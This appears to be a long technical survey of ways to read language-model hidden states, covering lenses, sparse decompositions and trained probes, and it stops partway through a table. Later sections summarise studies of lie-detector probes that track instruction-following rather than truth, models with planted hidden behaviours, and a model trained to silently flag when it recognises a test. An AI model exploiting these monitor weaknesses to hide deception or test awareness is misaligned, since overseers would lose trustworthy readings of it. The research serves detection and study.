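Each layer has its own matrix *A* and vector *b*. At the start of training, *A* leaves the hidden state unchanged. The researchers then run the model on ordinary text, measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final probabilities and those of the lens, and adjust *A* and *b* to reduce it. The model stays fixed, and the text needs no labels. They train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total.

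Unlike the logit lens, the tuned lens is trained to estimate the model's final prediction from an intermediate layer. Its estimates were much closer to the final distribution than the logit lens's in every model family tested, and far less biased towards particular words. A lens trained on LLaMA worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

In the toy example, the tuned lens would learn the swap and also give −4.0. But the later layers of a real model do much more than one matrix can copy, so training favors a lens that uses anything in the hidden state that correlates with the final prediction, whether or not the later layers use it. Suppose most restaurant reviews in the training text are hostile. The lens could learn to raise the score for "bad" as soon as the hidden state indicates a restaurant review, before the model has computed the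 tone of that particular review.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained matrix with one computed from how sensitive the model's output is to its hidden states. The aim is to find what a hidden state tends to make the model say, either now or later in the text.

The method starts from a small nudge. In the toy model, raising the first number of the middle-layer state by 0.01 raises the second number of the final state by 0.01 and changes nothing else. Doing the same for each of the three numbers fills a table of three rows and three columns, called a Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every final number with respect to every intermediate one. For a real model the procedure is:

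1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer and a position.
2. Compute the Jacobian from the hidden state there to the final hidden state at the same position, and to the final hidden state at every later position.
3. Average these tables over all positions and over many texts. The result is one matrix *J* for the layer.
4. To decode a hidden state, use

Jacobian lens scores = unembedding matrix × norm(*J* × *h*)

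In the toy model, *J* swaps the first two numbers, so *J* × *h* is (0.3, −2.0, 0.5) and the score is −4.0. If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves *h* unchanged, the formula is the same as the logit lens.

Step 3 averages the Jacobian across texts because the Jacobian for a single text mixes a hidden state's general tendency to bring up a word with effects specific to that text. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the general tendency, so they averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

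Fitting takes a lot of computation because each text needs one backward pass through the model for every number in the hidden state. *Sparse Readout Prism* puts the time at about 11 hours on one graphics processor for 100 texts and a 9-billion-parameter model. Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 texts were enough to beat the other two lenses in their tests, and that most details of the fitting procedure made little difference. They tried holding the attention weights fixed, using only the present position or only later ones, and taking medians instead of means.

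Some details vary between implementations. The standard lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the published code sums over later positions, whereas the formula averages over them, and that the code skips the first 16 positions of each text because the hidden states there are atypical. They also describe a refinement, the J++-lens, which sorts hidden states into eight clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and weights the clusters by how well they reveal known intermediate answers, so it requires labelled tasks as well as a body of text.

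These lenses score single tokens, which is a problem for moral terms that can span several tokens. In a transcript about blackmail, the Jacobian lens ranked the fragments "black" and "ext" highest. As a partial remedy, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally continue. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average over all words, and multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix. This lens returned "blackmail" as a whole word, and the same procedure could supply a vector for "impermissible". The researchers caution that it shares some of the tuned lens's faults, which is expected because it learns from what the model is about to say.

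### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on prompts that require the model to work out a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They used six kinds of prompt, including two-step factual questions, arithmetic and rhymes. A lens succeeded if it ranked the hidden word near the top in any layer.

The Jacobian lens did best on all six tests. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for factual questions and word associations, and larger for the other four. One factual prompt was about Mars, and its answer was "red". The Jacobian lens's top word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red" through the layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in lower layers it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" only further down its list.

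The researchers describe this as the tuned lens skipping ahead to the output. This follows directly from its training objective, which rewards matching the final prediction but not recovering an intermediate step. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on rhymes and word associations, because the next token there was a line break or a full stop. The order changes completely when the lenses are ranked by how well they predict the model's next token. The tuned lens was then best at every depth and the Jacobian lens was worst, behind even the logit lens in most of the network. So a claim that one lens is more accurate means little unless it specifies what accuracy was measured against.

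The inventors of the Jacobian lens ran these tests on their own company's models, using prompts chosen to have hidden intermediate words. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who work outside the company, found more mixed results. They planted hidden behaviours in a small Qwen model and decoded the resulting weight changes into words. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens ranked the word that revealed the behaviour higher in the typical layer than the logit lens did. When they combined all layers, it rarely improved on the logit lens because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

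The logit and Jacobian lenses agree closely in the last several layers, so the choice between them hardly matters there. Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens is very useful in practice, and it needs no fitting. Barez and colleagues add that the Jacobian lens becomes uninformative close to the output, where it only repeats the model's prediction.

In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, none of the lenses gave meaningful readings in roughly the first third of the network. The tuned lens looks better in these layers than it is, because its matrix *A* barely changed the hidden state and almost all of its difference from the logit lens came from *b*, which is the same for every text. Adding *b* can make the average prediction more realistic, but it doesn't help distinguish a good review from a bad one.

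### The pull towards frequent words

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to passages from Wikipedia. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked words were among the ten most frequent tokens in English, such as "the" and punctuation marks, compared with 33% at the output. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early top words. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with a statistical guess and refine it using the context in later layers.

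The lens could produce this pattern of frequent words in early layers even if the model isn't guessing them. If the hidden state contains little that the lens can use, the lens best matches the output on average by favouring frequent words, and the vector *b* can produce that effect. Gupta and colleagues checked the lens and concluded that the pattern reflects information in the early layers. The question is still open because Gurnee and colleagues examined *b* in Claude and not in Pythia. Either way, a high score for a common word in an early layer is poor evidence about the text.

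The same study tracked the words "positive" and "negative" as models classified film reviews, with four labelled examples in the prompt. In the first half of Pythia's layers, both labels rose to the top of the word ranking. The choice between them came later, and "positive" scored higher on average until the last layer. A researcher who used the difference between the two labels' scores in a middle layer would therefore classify most reviews as positive, including hostile ones. Subtracting that layer's average difference, calculated over equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, would correct this.

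Unlike the frequency result, the two stages don't depend on the lens. Gupta and colleagues copied hidden states from the review task into a run where the model was answering a multiple-choice question. When they copied states in an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D, but when they did so in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative".

### What the average derivative picks up

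An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, so it isn't obvious what the Jacobian lens measures. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength with which the lens responds to a direction in the hidden state is a product:

response = size of the effect × consistency across positions × consistency across texts

The size is the average distance that a nudge along the direction moves the final hidden state. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a nudge always moves the final state by 2 units. If the movement is the same at every later position and in every text, the response is 2. If the movement in half of the texts is opposite to that in the other half, the average is zero and the lens can't detect the direction.

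This formula should capture the overall tone of a review well, because tone affects many later words in much the same way. (Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example of something steady, and the type of the next word as an example of something that changes quickly.) It should capture sarcasm poorly, because a direction that turns praise into criticism and criticism into praise would make "good" more likely in some texts and less likely in others. Averaging over the texts would hide this effect, even if it were large in every text.

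Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the lens differently, as an approximation to the best linear forecast of the average final hidden state at the present and later positions. They prove that the average Jacobian equals the slope of that forecast if the hidden states follow a normal distribution. Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states don't, because a few of their entries are far larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this source of error. They measured it in Qwen3-8B, along with the error from treating the later layers as linear. Both errors shrank towards the output and were largest in the early layers, which may explain why the lens gives nonsense there.

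They also found that a small number of position pairs account for most of the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a nearby one, and others involve a few special positions that influence much of the text or collect information from it. So in practice, the "now or later" in the lens's definition mostly means now or soon. Keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest effects made the lens better at revealing intermediate concepts.

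### Several senses in one score

Even a perfect lens returns words, and a word such as "wrong" can mean immoral or incorrect. Both meanings contribute to the same score because they share one vector in the unembedding matrix.

Matteo He and colleagues, who wrote *Sparse Readout Prism*, developed a way to separate them. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding matrix itself, instead of on hidden states. It rewrites each token's vector as the average vector plus a weighted sum of a few features, plus a remainder. Different words can share a feature, and one word can use several. Whatever state a lens passes to the unembedding matrix, the difference between the scores of two words then splits into

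logit difference = sum over features of (difference in the two words' weights × the state's dot product with the feature) + remainder

For the sentence "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens score on a small Qwen model was 20.37 higher for "bug" than for "insect". The average vector cancels in this difference because both words contain it. The features contributed 20.43 and the remainder −0.06, and the largest contributions came from features for software defects. In a sentence about insects, features related to insects contributed more to the score for "bug".

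The researchers tested this on 20 ambiguous words with labelled contexts. For each sense of a word, they picked the eight features that best distinguished it in training examples, then assigned each new context to the sense whose features contributed most. Averaged over senses, this method was correct 89.9% of the time in the small Qwen model and 92.3% in a model with 9 billion parameters. With shuffled training labels, accuracy was about 41% in both. A classifier that used the whole decoded state reached 95.8% and 97.1%, so a few features hold most of the information about a word's sense.

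The study didn't test "wrong", but its method suits the word well. If most of a moral score comes from features that "wrong" shares with "incorrect" and "mistaken", the score probably isn't measuring disapproval.

The decomposition has errors of its own. The features alone gave the right sign for 92.6% of 8,009 logit differences in six models, with a median error of 10.1%. The features also depend on the training run. When two dictionaries agreed on a group of related words, a third trained the same way recovered about three quarters of them. Relying on a group of related features is therefore safer than relying on any single one.

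### The text used to fit the lens

He and colleagues then used the method on a more serious problem, which is that the words a tuned or Jacobian lens produces depend on the text used to fit it. In one case they gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom and took the hidden state at layer 26. For that same hidden state, a Jacobian lens fitted on English text ranked "London" first, while one fitted on Chinese text ranked "伦敦" (London) first.

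To see how common this is, they fitted lenses on 100 web texts per language and decoded the same hidden states with each lens. The table shows the share of prompts for which two Jacobian lenses produced different top words, at the first and last of the four layers tested.

| Model | Fitting texts | First layer tested | Last layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, 8 billion parameters | English and Chinese | 100% | 64–65% |
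| Ministral | English and other English texts | 8% | 4% |
| Ministral | Chinese and other Chinese texts | 10% | 5% |
| Qwen, 9 billion parameters | English and Chinese | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen | English and German | 80% | 29% |

The refits within one language show that the disagreement doesn't come from using only 100 texts, since a fresh sample in the same language rarely changed the top word. Using 300 texts per lens on Qwen left the disagreement about the same. The effect isn't only due to script, because it also appeared with German, which shares its alphabet with English. Linear translations similar to the tuned lens had the same problem, with English and Chinese fits disagreeing on up to 94% of prompts at one layer. Keeping the English text and changing only the type of lens also changed the top word for about half of the prompts or more.

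The fitting text affects which features contribute to a lens's top word, but it affects the choice of word much more. He and colleagues identified the feature that contributed most to each lens's top word. At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses shared this feature on 75% of prompts, although their top words matched on only 49%. When the top words differed, the feature was still the same in 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral. The full lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of about 0.70 between languages, compared with 0.98 or more between refits in one language and less than 0.10 between different concepts.

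The study varied the language of the fitting text, but not its subject or tone. Researchers who measure sentiment could next test whether a lens fitted on angry product reviews would score "terrible" higher for the same hidden state than one fitted on an encyclopedia. He and colleagues propose a similar test for safety research that would vary how often the fitting text mentions oversight.

### Do multilingual models think in English?

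The idea that language models think in English comes in large part from lens readings. Wendler and colleagues argued in 2024 that Llama 2 passes through an English-like stage even when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English (recounted in Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026, *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*). When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, next to the Chinese answer. They then swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the output changed from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". They suggest that the model "in some sense" thinks in English.

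The exchange is good evidence that the model uses these directions, but much weaker evidence that they are English, because the label comes from the lens. A lens fitted on Chinese text might well label the same direction with the Chinese word for "big", and the exchange would work just as well.

Bayazit and colleagues show that the language estimated for a hidden state depends on the method, even when the fitting text doesn't change. They used three methods on the same hidden states from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the logit lens and the tuned lens, they generated short continuations from intermediate layers and ran a language detector on them. The third method grouped hidden states from many languages into one cluster per language, then assigned each new state to one of these clusters. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens identified a large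 share of the states as English, while the tuned lens and the clusters tended to identify the language of the question.

Each of these results has a mundane explanation. The logit lens is biased towards certain words, which are plausibly English in models trained mostly on English. The tuned lens predicts the model's final output, which is in the language of the question. The clusters come from the language of the input text, so they may only reflect that language. Bayazit and colleagues note that there is no known right answer to check against, and they don't favour one method over the others.

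Comparisons between models using the same method are more reliable. When translating between two non-English languages, Llama 2 gave English words a high probability across many layers. Aya-23, a multilingual model, did so less, and Apertus, the most multilingual of the three, did so least. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) similarly found that Qwen3 shifted towards English tokens at an earlier layer than two models with Japanese training. That study treats its lens readings as suggestive, not as causal evidence.

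Other experiments suggest, more narrowly, that models default to English and the Latin alphabet. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) added up the logit lens probabilities of English function words while a model translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk. The total rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. When the target was Russian, Cyrillic letters had at most 10% of the probability until layer 23 and reached 97% at layer 33. Activation patching put the changes at mostly the same layers, so they aren't just a product of the lens. However, the source text in these examples was English, which may have raised the probability of English words.

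Latin letters in a lens aren't always English, so someone who only counts scripts could mistake another language for it. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2 to rewrite the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In the middle and upper layers, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", which spell the Malayalam word in Latin letters. They chose Llama 2 for the illustration because its vocabulary has whole Devanagari characters. Llama 3 splits them into bytes, so the lens shows unreadable fragments. A language whose words have no tokens of their own will seem absent from the middle layers, even if the model is using it there.

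The evidence supports the view that models share representations between languages, and that in many models these are closer to English words than to words in other languages, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the intermediate computation takes place in English. Similarly, seeing "disgusting" in the middle layers through a lens doesn't establish that a model "privately disapproves". The hidden state may well affect the output, but the word shown depends partly on which lens the researcher chose.

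### What a lens measurement should report

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to accept false statements placed in a special part of its prompt, then tested whether it still represented them as false. For each token of the answer, they decoded the middle layers with a Jacobian lens and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong", "incorrect" and "mistaken" appeared. The original model scored much higher with a false statement in the prompt than without one. The trained model scored about the same for false statements as for true ones.

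A report should first describe the lens and the text used to fit it. Sutradhar and Roger fitted one lens on the original model, using a small set of general texts, and applied it to the trained models too. This keeps the measure constant when comparing models. But if training changed how the later layers use the hidden state, the old lens would be slightly out of date, and falsity words could appear less strongly for that reason alone. The successful transfer from LLaMA to Vicuna is reassuring, although it involved the tuned lens. Refitting the lens on the trained model and on a second body of text would show how much the results depend on each choice. A report should also give the number of texts and the version of the code.

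Researchers should choose the range of layers before they see the scores, or show the curve over all layers, because a model with 40 layers gives them 40 chances to find the result they expect. They should also report the token position. Agreement between two lenses over several neighbouring layers is more convincing than a peak in a single layer. Researchers can also use a lens curve to choose where to train a probe, which may find information about the concept that no output word expresses.

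The word list can change the conclusion as much as the lens can. Sutradhar and Roger included the Chinese terms that Qwen tends to use. With English words alone, a fall in the score might only mean that the model had switched from English to Chinese words for the same doubt. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) added up synonyms in 13 languages, but applied a threshold of 0.1 to the probabilities to avoid false matches. Such a threshold removes weak preferences, and its effect depends on whether the lens normalises the hidden state, which it did not in that study. A report should therefore give the exact tokens, any threshold, how the researchers combined the scores, and the intended sense of ambiguous words such as "wrong".

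## Training a probe on hidden states

Before lenses existed, researchers measured sentiment inside a language model using labelled reviews instead of the words for the concept that a lens requires. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a recurrent network, an older design that reads one character at a time and updates a single list of 4,096 numbers as it goes. They then trained a small classifier to tell favourable reviews from hostile ones using the list as it stood at the end of each review. The classifier used surprisingly few of the numbers, and one of them, which became known as the sentiment neuron, held almost all the information about sentiment.

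On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this one number was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. An earlier classifier that only counted words and short phrases had reached 91.87%, so the accuracy was not exceptional. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports the more impressive result that a classifier on the 4,096 numbers needed only 11 labelled sentences to match an earlier neural network trained on 6,920. The neuron's value also changed sensibly within a text. When a reviewer wrote that nearly everything "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence.

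The results were weaker on other kinds of text. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the full classifier reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below a phrase-counting classifier's 95.64%. Training it on 10,000 times as many labels raised its accuracy by little more than one percentage point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model, which was trained on product reviews, had learned little about hospitality or location. *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, which re-examined the neuron, advises caution in interpreting single neurons. Today's models usually spread a concept over many numbers, so researchers now train probes on the whole hidden state.

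### The procedure

1. Collect texts for which the value of the concept is known, such as reviews with star ratings, and set some aside for validation.
2. Run the model on each text and save the hidden state at one layer and one token position.
3. Find weights that separate the hidden states of favourable reviews from those of hostile ones.
4. Repeat this for other layers and keep the layer that does best on the validation texts.
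5. Test the finished probe on texts of another kind, for example on hotel reviews if the training texts were about films.

The usual method for step 3 is logistic regression, which looks for a vector *w* and a number *b* such that

log-odds that the text is favourable = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the hidden state. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the correct labels are as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. At the last layer, the formula for a pair of answer words has the same form, except that *w* is the difference between the two word vectors and *b* is zero. A logit difference is therefore a probe with weights from the unembedding matrix instead of from labelled texts.

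A simpler method, difference of means, sets *w* to the average hidden state of the favourable reviews minus that of the hostile ones. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies this difference by the inverse of a covariance matrix, which gives less weight to anything that varies a lot among reviews with the same label.

The token position should be comparable across texts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) train their own probe at the token that marks the end of the assistant's turn, because it is the same in every conversation and means little by itself. They choose the earliest layer with the highest validation score. For two older probes, this rule would have picked layers 4 and 5 of a 70-billion-parameter model, so they used a separate dataset to choose the layers for those probes. When validation texts come from the same source as the training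 texts, the highest score can go to a layer where the probe relies on superficial features.

Test texts should come from a different source for the same reason. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) warns that its test accuracy may be misleading, because one language model wrote all the training and test examples from the same prompt. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a harder test, training probes to predict teachers' scores for student essays on seven assignments and testing them on an eighth. However, they trained a separate probe for each attention head (1,024 for the smallest Llama 2 chat model) and reported the head that did best on the test essays. They acknowledge that their scores therefore don't show an advantage over earlier methods.

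Most of the results below are given as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a probe gives three favourable reviews the scores 3, 1 and −1, and two hostile reviews the scores 0 and −2, the favourable review has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a reversed ranking gives 0. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the AUC, so a high AUC doesn't show that scores above zero mean approval.

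### Labels that go together with something else

Training a probe doesn't require a word for the concept, but the probe can rely on anything that correlates with the labels. In an example from Park and colleagues, a gender probe responds to French because the French texts in the training data are mostly about men.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a hidden state has one number for gender (+1 for men, −1 for women) and one for language (+2 for French, −2 for English). In the training set, three of the four texts about men are in French, and three of the four about women are in English. The averages are (1, 1) for men and (−1, −1) for women, so the difference of means is (2, 2). The word pairs "king" and "queen" and "roi" and "reine" give the direction (1, 0), because both words in each pair are in the same language and language cancels. The table compares the two directions.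 Positive scores mean "man".

| Text | Number in training set | Difference of means | Discriminant analysis | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, about a man | 3 | +6 | +9.3 | +1 |
| English, about a man | 1 | −2 | +6.7 | +1 |
| French, about a woman | 1 | +2 | −6.7 | −1 |
| English, about a woman | 3 | −6 | −9.3 | −1 |

The difference of means classifies six of the eight training texts correctly, but it does so by detecting French. It would be wrong on every French text about women and every English text about men.

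Discriminant analysis does better here because texts about the same gender vary in language. The language number has a variance of 3 within each gender group. If the gender number has a variance of 0.25 within each group, dividing by the variances changes the weights from (2, 2) to (8, 0.67), and gender decides every case. This works only because the training set contains exceptions, such as English texts about men. If every text about a man were French and every text about a woman English, the labels would fit both concepts equally well, and no method could determine which one the researcher meant.

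A probe trained to detect sentiment can learn to detect length or topic instead if the favourable reviews are longer or mostly about hotels. The best remedy is to choose the training texts so that likely confounders are equally common under both labels.

### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by memorising a label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes labelled each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

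A linear probe trained on hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 model, was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% accurate on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could memorise almost anything, so its extra 0.1 points are weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the extra layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed accuracy on the real task.

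Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline in their 2026 survey, but there are good objections to treating selectivity as an exact measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the control task is rather trivial, since a lookup table with no learned weights would correctly label every word that appeared in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. The score on a control task therefore depends on both the hidden states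 and the probe's capacity to memorise.

A researcher could adapt the idea to reviews by assigning one random label to all reviews of each film. A probe that predicts these labels for new reviews can recognise films, so it could also have learned which films are popular instead of whether a review is favourable.

Control tasks don't detect whether a probe has learned a property that is merely correlated with the label. A gender probe that responds to French would score well on the gender labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high. Detecting the mistake would require texts in which language and gender aren't correlated.

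### Probes on new kinds of data

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested whether removing correlations from the labels helps a probe work on new data. They put questions from the quiz dataset TriviaQA to three chat models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and labelled the answers correct or incorrect. An ordinary probe learned these labels from the last token of each answer. It could exploit, for example, a tendency for wrong answers to be longer.

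For the alternative, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. Each kind of answer appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not predict the label from the answer's length alone or the added word alone. It had to combine the added word with information about whether the answer was correct.

In Google's Gemma 2, the ordinary probe had an AUC of 0.769 on new TriviaQA questions, slightly above the balanced probe's 0.759. On two other question sets, its AUC fell to 0.654 and 0.541, while the balanced probe scored 0.745 and 0.653. Across all three models, the balanced probe did better in five of six tests on other question sets. The two probes also used different tokens, so the labels may not explain all of the difference. In one of the other question sets, the questions were often ambiguous, and the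 automatic check labelled requests for clarification as wrong answers.

In this study, small neural network probes usually beat linear ones, and Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the information about correctness. Their labels could explain some of this gap. A linear probe adds up evidence from parts of a hidden state, but here a correct answer should count towards one label after "True" and towards the other after "False". A sum can't do this unless the model has already computed whether the added word fits. The essays didn't require combining two pieces of information in this way, and Chi and colleagues found that linear probes worked better than small networks on new assignments.

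von Klinski and colleagues examined eight published probes for truth, lies and deception, all of them linear. They had three models answer questions as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes gave the true answers higher scores than the false ones. But the instructions differed too, since only the false answers followed a prompt to play a character. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt.

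In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. For example, the model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and its reply was either "(13)" or "[11]". The table shows AUCs for some of the probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
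| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| About 130,000 true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus questions that the model must answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUC of 0.032 means the probe nearly always scored "[11]" above "(13)". It had learned to detect whether a reply follows instructions, which usually coincides with truth because models are trained to be honest. The largest training set didn't prevent this. The last row shows the researchers' own probe, whose training data includes questions where only a false answer follows the instructions, so the two no longer coincide.

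The researchers designed that probe's training data with these confounders in mind, which makes its perfect score less impressive. They also found a sign that other confounders remain. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly on the test with the formatting instruction and on two similar tests, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

A sentiment probe needs similar tests. A researcher could ask a model to write a hostile review of a film it would normally praise, or collect polite complaints and rude compliments. If the probe's scores follow the instruction or the politeness, it isn't measuring sentiment.

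### Using a lens to decide where to probe

A model with 40 layers and a text of 1,000 tokens offers 40,000 places to train a probe. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, propose to choose among them with a Jacobian lens, before collecting any labels. They add up the probability that the lens gives to all the words for a concept and take the logarithm:

loudness = log(sum of the lens probabilities of the concept's words)

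Loudness measures how strongly the concept comes up at a position, but not which value it has. For sentiment, "good" and "awful" would both add to loudness. Loudness at the output is the total probability of the answer words.

The researchers tested the idea on two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as they navigated small mazes. At each step, a model reasoned in writing and then answered "UP", "DOWN", "LEFT" or "RIGHT". To find out which move the model favoured partway through its reasoning, the researchers cut the reasoning off at a given token, made the model answer immediately, and used that answer as the token's label.

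The word list for GPT-OSS-20B had 446 tokens. The researchers started from a few direction words, had a program add tokens with similar spellings or meanings, including translations, and removed some obvious mistakes. They then computed loudness throughout the written reasoning. Direction words were loudest at layer 15 on average, so they picked the 20 loudest positions at that layer in each piece of reasoning. For Qwen, they used layer 27 and 60 positions.

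They also used the lens as a classifier by taking whichever of the four answer words it scored highest. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the four moves, so guessing scores 0.25.

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Lens alone, loud positions | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| Linear probe, loud positions | 0.800 | 0.503 |
| Small neural network, loud positions | 0.860 | 0.621 |
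| Linear probe, random positions | 0.655 | 0.347 |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the lens was almost useless for predicting the move, while a linear probe was right 80% of the time at the same positions. In layers 11 to 16, the lens ranked "DOWN" highest of the four moves at 73% to 88% of positions. Its accuracy was higher in late layers but never above 43%.

The gap shows that a hidden state can contain a concept's value in a form that the answer words don't reveal, even when the lens ranks words for the concept highest. A researcher who saw "DOWN" ranked first and concluded that the model planned to move down would usually be wrong. Likewise, a middle layer that strongly favours "bad" through a lens may only show that the model is processing some kind of evaluation.

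Word scores may contain more information about the move than the comparison suggests, because it used raw scores and part of the lens's failure is a constant preference for one word. Subtracting each word's average score, as one does with a neutral text, might recover some of the difference. The probe also had the advantage of learning from labelled positions in 2,880 pieces of reasoning, while the lens had no labels.

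Loudness was a good predictor of the probe's accuracy. When Dimofte and colleagues sorted all the positions in GPT-OSS-20B into ten groups by loudness, accuracy rose almost steadily from the quietest group to the loudest. The trend remained when they excluded every direction word and the two tokens on either side, so it was not just due to the model having written "left" or "right" there. Many of the loudest remaining tokens were commas, brackets and digits in coordinates. At the comma in one such pair, "(7, 1)", the loudness was −0.118, which means the lens assigned about 89% of its probability to direction words.

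They ran two further checks. The loudness of words about the maze's layout, such as "wall", didn't predict how well the probe identified the move, so loudness doesn't simply mark positions that are informative about everything. They also trained probes to tell whether the goal was to the left or right of the model, which they could determine from the maze without querying the model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the accuracy of a linear probe rose from 0.60 in the quietest group to 0.91 in the loudest, where chance is 0.5. The side of the goal often determines the next move, so this check doesn't fully separate information about the maze from information about the model's upcoming move.

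The method was more useful for choosing positions than for choosing layers. In GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes did about equally well anywhere from layer 11 to layer 20, and the best layer was 17, not 15, so taking a middle layer would have worked as well. At every layer, probes did better on loud positions than on random ones. Loud positions also gave better results than the punctuation at the ends of sentences, where earlier work had found that models partly summarise sentiment.

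A linear probe trained on loud positions scored 0.800 on other loud positions and 0.609 on random ones. A probe trained on random positions scored lower on loud positions (0.751) but higher on random ones (0.655). A broad sample is therefore better training data for a probe that will be used at every token, though its results are more trustworthy at loud positions.

The evidence comes from two models, one type of maze and one concept. Probes for the contents of the maze's cells performed too poorly to show whether loudness helps there. Sentiment may also behave differently from a choice between four moves, because words like "good" are common in texts that don't evaluate anything.

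### When the word list decides the result

A lens can do better than a probe when the probe's training labels don't match the concept of interest. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to detect whether a model had recognised that it was being tested. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. The sign gave them a label for every prompt.

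They fitted lenses and ten probes on the original model, without using the section sign, and applied them to the trained model. They tried several ways of adding up the lens probabilities of words about testing, some of which also subtracted the probabilities of words about real use. Varying the word lists as well gave 22 scores. The table shows how well two of these scores and the best probe predicted the section sign just before the model began to reason.

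| Prompts | Lens, one published word list | Lens, extended word list | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations with users | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
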